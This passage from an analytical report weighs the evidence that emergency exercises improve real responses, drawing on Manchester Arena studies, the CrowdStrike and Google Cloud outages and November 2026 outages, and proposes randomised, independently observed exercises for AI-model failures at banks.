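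The Kirkpatrick model, a common scheme for judging training, has four levels: whether participants liked the training, what they learned, whether they behaved differently afterwards, and whether the organisation's results improved. The first two are easy to measure at the exercise itself. Measuring the last two usually requires a real emergency, which seldom happens soon after an exercise.

#### The Manchester Arena bombing

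Exercises improved the response to the Manchester Arena bombing on 22 May 2017, in which a suicide bomber killed 22 people and another 116 needed medical treatment. Two months earlier, local health services had held two one-day exercises on mass casualties. Exercise Elsa was a tabletop discussion for 108 people, mainly commanders. Exercise Socrates ran in real time, with 187 simulated casualties. Both used a new plan for distributing patients among hospitals, which responders followed on the night of the bombing.

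Skryabina and colleagues surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to terrorist attacks that year, 79 of them in Manchester. Thirty-six had taken part in a recent exercise and 50 had not. The groups clearly differed on only one of the 18 main ratings, personal training, which those who had taken part rated higher (3.61 on average against 3.06). They did not rate their own performance, the clarity of their roles or their organisation's coordination significantly higher. Luck is a poor explanation for the difference in training ratings (p = 0.001), even though at least one of 18 comparisons is quite likely to look significant by luck.

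The other 17 results don't show that the exercises had no effect. Staff who had taken part in an exercise rated their own performance at 4.06, and those who hadn't rated theirs at 3.94. With so few people, the true difference could plausibly be anything from about a quarter of a point against those who had taken part to nearly half a point in their favour. The two groups also worked side by side, and one responder recalled colleagues being glad that somebody present knew what to do. If an exercise helps a whole hospital, comparing individuals within it will hide much of the benefit.

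The interviews are more persuasive than the ratings because they connect particular lessons to particular actions. One of the 21 interviewees had learned in the exercise to leave room in the operating theatres for head injuries, and did so after the bombing. Another thought commanders would not have chosen the new plan without the confidence they gained from Socrates. However, these are recollections from five to seven months later, and Public Health England, which employed some of the researchers, had helped with the exercises. The researchers call their findings "strong objective evidence", which seems too generous for a study that relies on people's judgements of themselves.

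In the study's survey, 24 of the 28 respondents who had attended Socrates said it had made a difference to their response, compared with 5 of the 13 who had attended Elsa. This suggests that real-time exercises like Socrates help more than discussions like Elsa, though 13 is a very small group and eight people had attended both.

#### Tests, ratings and missing replies

Other studies measured participants before and after training. *Educating, training, and exercising for infectious disease control* summarises one in which 120 people rated their own skills at an average of 2.2 out of 5 beforehand and 4.0 afterwards. The average rose to 4.3 at a later follow-up, but only 59 people replied. If the other 61 would have averaged 3.7, the group as a whole had not improved any further. In a larger study in the same review, more than 800 people took a 15-question test before and after a course on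 emergency preparedness. Their average score rose from 72 to 94, so people can learn facts from training.

In *Disaster Preparedness Training for Emergency Medicine Residents Using a Tabletop Exercise*, trainee doctors answered different questions on the same topics before and after the exercise, so nobody could do well by remembering the earlier answers. A study cited in *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises* also had observers score participants' skills against a checklist. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* offers weaker evidence from self-assessment, with over 85% of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreeing that they were better prepared after a tabletop exercise.

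Three of these six studies relied only on participants' own accounts, and the other three also tested knowledge. None measured whether people who had rehearsed performed better in a real emergency than people who had not. Six studies can't represent the whole field, but they show how easily a study can end up measuring participants' confidence. Confidence would be a poor measure for banks, given how confident participants in Quantum Dawn VIII were about crises they had not tested. The results also apply to AI only by analogy, partly because hospital staff know there is an emergency when the ambulances arrive, whereas a bank may not discover that a model is faulty for days.

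### Exercises and three recent sets of outages

#### CrowdStrike, July 2024

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed Windows computers at many firms. This closely resembles a bad update to a shared AI model, except that a crash is easier to notice. Eight months earlier, American firms had rehearsed losing a shared supplier in an exercise called Quantum Dawn VII.

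*CrowdStrike outage*, a review by Britain's FCA, credits firms' own tests, not sector exercises, with helping them respond. It found that firms "benefitted from having tested scenarios" that were severe but plausible, including some that hit several important services at once. Firms that had tested their communication plans also responded quickly.

The FCA gives no figures, so readers cannot tell whether testing saved a firm ten minutes or two days. It also praises firms for mapping their services and for having good contacts at their suppliers. The best-run firms probably did both as well as testing, and some might have recovered just as fast without the tests. Consumers suffered little harm overall, which leaves less room for a large difference between firms. The FCA also has an interest in finding that the tests help, because its own rules require them.

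#### Google Cloud, October 2026

Before the outage of 20 October 2026, engineers found problems during a quarterly generator test at Google Cloud's London site on 14 October (Google Cloud, 2026). To make repairs, they opened a breaker on one of the site's two main power feeds, which left the site running on the other. At 6.53 in the morning on 20 October, an underground cable fault cut the remaining feed.

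Batteries should have kept the computers running for about five minutes while the generators started. But the generators' controller still sensed voltage on the feed that engineers had disconnected, so it treated the power supply as healthy and never started them. A backup controller ran the same logic and also failed to start them. Staff tried to switch the power remotely, but the controller blocked that. The computers lost power at about 7:00, and most customers' services were back by 1:08.

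The generator test found a real weakness, but the repair left the site exposed to a worse one. The same can happen after an exercise if a bank switches off its old fraud filter to fix a fault the exercise revealed. The bank needs a safe way to operate during the repair as well as a deadline for finishing it.

Customers also moved their work to neighbouring zones, which didn't have enough capacity for all of it, so some of their backup plans failed. This is similar to the earlier example of ten banks and two AI providers, except that the neighbouring zones slowed down rather than collapsing.

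SIMEX 26 rehearsed the loss of a cloud provider in the same month as the Google Cloud outage, but the timing doesn't show whether the exercise helped. If the exercise came first, firms had at most a few weeks to change their systems, and if it came second, it couldn't have helped. Comparing affected and unaffected firms would also be difficult, because it isn't always clear which firms were affected. KSL's *Google Cloud outage in UK eases after impacting digital banks* includes ING Germany, which reported trouble with its app that morning but saw no sign that an outside supplier was responsible. Users also reported an outage at Royal Mail, which said its deliveries were unaffected.

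The best evidence on whether exercises help may come from the authorities. *Europe's financial regulators query Google over cloud outage that hit banks* (Seers and Howcroft, 2026) reports that, the day after the Google cloud outage, the European Banking Authority was asking Google for details. Parliament's Treasury Committee had also written to the Bank of England and the FCA about their response, the scale of the disruption and any financial harm. It would also help to ask each bank whether it had rehearsed this kind of failure and, if so, what it did differently on the day as a result.

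#### The outages of November 2026

Several large organisations had outages within a week in November. Microsoft's email and office services failed on the 11th, partly because of a hidden defect in a network fix. On the 13th a network malfunction at the US Federal Aviation Administration halted flights nationwide for more than four hours. A software bug delayed transactions at JPMorgan Chase on the 16th. On the 17th an internal update disrupted Apple's services, and the National Security Agency lost a classified network during maintenance.

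The US government and the companies said there was no evidence of a link or a cyberattack (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, 2026). Microsoft also ruled out AI as the cause of its outage. It is not publicly clear what these organisations had rehearsed. In Britain, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, blamed the country's dependence on a few American suppliers (UK Parliament, *Committee Chair comments on ongoing Microsoft Outlook outages*, 2026). Exercises can prepare organisations for that dependence, but they don't reduce it.

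These outages are not evidence against Quantum Dawn VIII and GridEx VIII, which had taken place a year earlier, because neither exercise could have stopped Microsoft from installing a defective fix. Large outages are also too rare for a few good or bad months to show much about whether exercises work, so a quiet November would not have been evidence in their favour.

Suppose a sector has two major outages a year on average, and exercises reduce the average to 1.5. Assume also that outages strike at random and that researchers know the old average exactly. The number of years of records they would need to detect the change is roughly

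((1.645 × √2 + 0.842 × √1.5) ÷ (2 − 1.5))² ≈ 45

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the standard values for a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of spotting a real improvement. Nobody will be using the same AI models in 45 years, or in two. Researchers will learn much sooner by measuring how firms respond to each failure, such as how long they take to start a fallback and how many payments arrive late.

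### Why the published reports are weak evidence

The organisers of an exercise usually write the public account of it. SIFMA writes its reports with Protiviti, which presumably wants to work on the next exercise. In Britain the industry helps to run SIMEX through CMORG, so the people who run the exercise overlap with those who take part. Organisers can fairly reply that nobody else understands the exercise as well, and that their reports contain embarrassing findings, such as the figure on access passes, which SIFMA didn't have to publish.

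Participation is often voluntary, including in the Bank of England's stress tests, and firms that volunteer may be better prepared than the rest. If 70 of 100 firms take part and 63 of them cope, the organisers can report a success rate of 90%. If only half of the 30 absent firms would have coped, the rate for the whole sector would be 78%. Requiring every firm to take part would remove this bias, but firms might then treat the exercise as an exam and try to hide their problems.

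The main argument for confidentiality is that it makes firms more willing to reveal their weaknesses. A bank that expects its customers and rivals to read about its mistakes will send its best team, prepare answers in advance and avoid anything risky. If the results stay private, it can admit that its fallback has never worked. Private reports to individual firms, like the Danish ones, make such admissions easier and keep attackers from learning about unrepaired weaknesses.

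These are good reasons to keep names and technical details secret, but not to withhold how many firms met a deadline or how many of the last exercise's recommendations are still open. Firms can also discuss their failures publicly. Google published an account of its misconfigured controllers about two weeks after the outage, although it had less to hide than the participants in a private exercise because millions of people had already noticed the failure.

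Firms often help to write the scenarios that will test them. They know which failures are realistic, but they may also steer the organisers away from the one they fear most. Drawing on records of real incidents could partly correct for this. *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* argues that performance in an exercise can stand in for real performance only if the scenario represents a real incident well, so scenarios should include the difficulties that responders met in real emergencies. To identify these, two reviewers independently read 90 after-action reports on the H1N1 flu pandemic and three American hurricanes. Financial organisers could review reports on real outages in the same way and add difficulties that no participant has proposed, such as a backup zone running out of capacity.

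Repeated findings are harder to interpret than critics sometimes assume. If two exercises in a row reveal poor communication, firms may have fixed nothing, or they may have fixed their phone lists before the organisers made the second scenario harder by cutting off the phones. Readers can't tell which from the reports unless some part of the test stays the same.

### How to make AI exercises comparable

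Organisers should test firms before and after they rehearse, ideally with a comparison group. For example, they could take 24 banks and choose 12 at random to rehearse an AI failure first. All 24 would take a short unannounced test before the rehearsal and another three months after it, and the other 12 would rehearse after the second test. Suppose the banks that rehearsed first cut their average time to start a fallback from 95 minutes to 55, while the others improved from 90 minutes to 75. The rehearsal would then probably account for only 25 minutes of the 40-minute gain, because the other banks improved by 15 minutes without it.

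The two tests should be equally hard but not identical, or the banks' staff will remember the answer. Half the banks could face a faulty fraud model first and a faulty credit model second, while the other half face them in the opposite order. Banks still waiting for the rehearsal may get some of its benefit through shared suppliers and staff who change jobs, which would make the rehearsal look less useful than it was.

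A third test a year later would show how quickly the benefit fades. One Manchester responder wondered whether the training would have worked as well after six months. English hospitals already have a timetable that would suit repeated measurement. Skryabina and colleagues list a communication exercise every six months, a tabletop exercise every year and a major live exercise every three years.

AI makes repeat runs harder to compare because a supplier may have replaced the model in the meantime. A bank that does better the second time may just have a model whose mistakes are easier to spot. Organisers can save the faulty outputs from the first run and use them again with staff who haven't seen them. They should also test the current model separately, since a bank needs to handle the system it uses.

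Observers can easily time decisions if they agree beforehand when each clock starts and stops. But scoring on speed alone would reward a bank for quickly switching off a model that was working well. Organisers should include some false alarms, and count the late payments and missed frauds that result from each decision.

The observers should not work for the participants or for a consultancy that hopes to sell them a remedy. Two observers could score the same recording separately to see whether they agree. Skryabina and colleagues checked their interview coding in a similar way. A second researcher coded two transcripts independently, and the results matched at least 88% of the time.

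Google's outage report is a good model for tracking fixes. It lists each repair with a completion date or target date, and some entries require a new test of the generators under full load. A sector exercise could go further and treat a weakness as closed only after a successful retest. That would stop a firm from closing an item by writing an untested policy.

A published minimum set of results could be quite short:

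| Subject | What organisers publish |
|---|---|
| Participation | Numbers of firms invited, taking part and withdrawing, by size |
| Prior knowledge | Whether firms knew the date, the subject or the fault |
| Decisions | Typical and slowest times, and the share that observers judged sound |
| Vital service | Payments late or wrongly released, or the equivalent in another sector |
| Comparison | The same figures from the baseline run and from firms that had not rehearsed |
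| Earlier weaknesses | Numbers open, repaired and successfully retested |

None of this requires naming a firm, though in a small sector the organisers may have to leave out the slowest time because others would guess whose it was. Regulators could collect the same figures, in confidence, after every large real outage. They could then check whether the banks that started a fallback quickly in the exercise also did so when a supplier actually failed.
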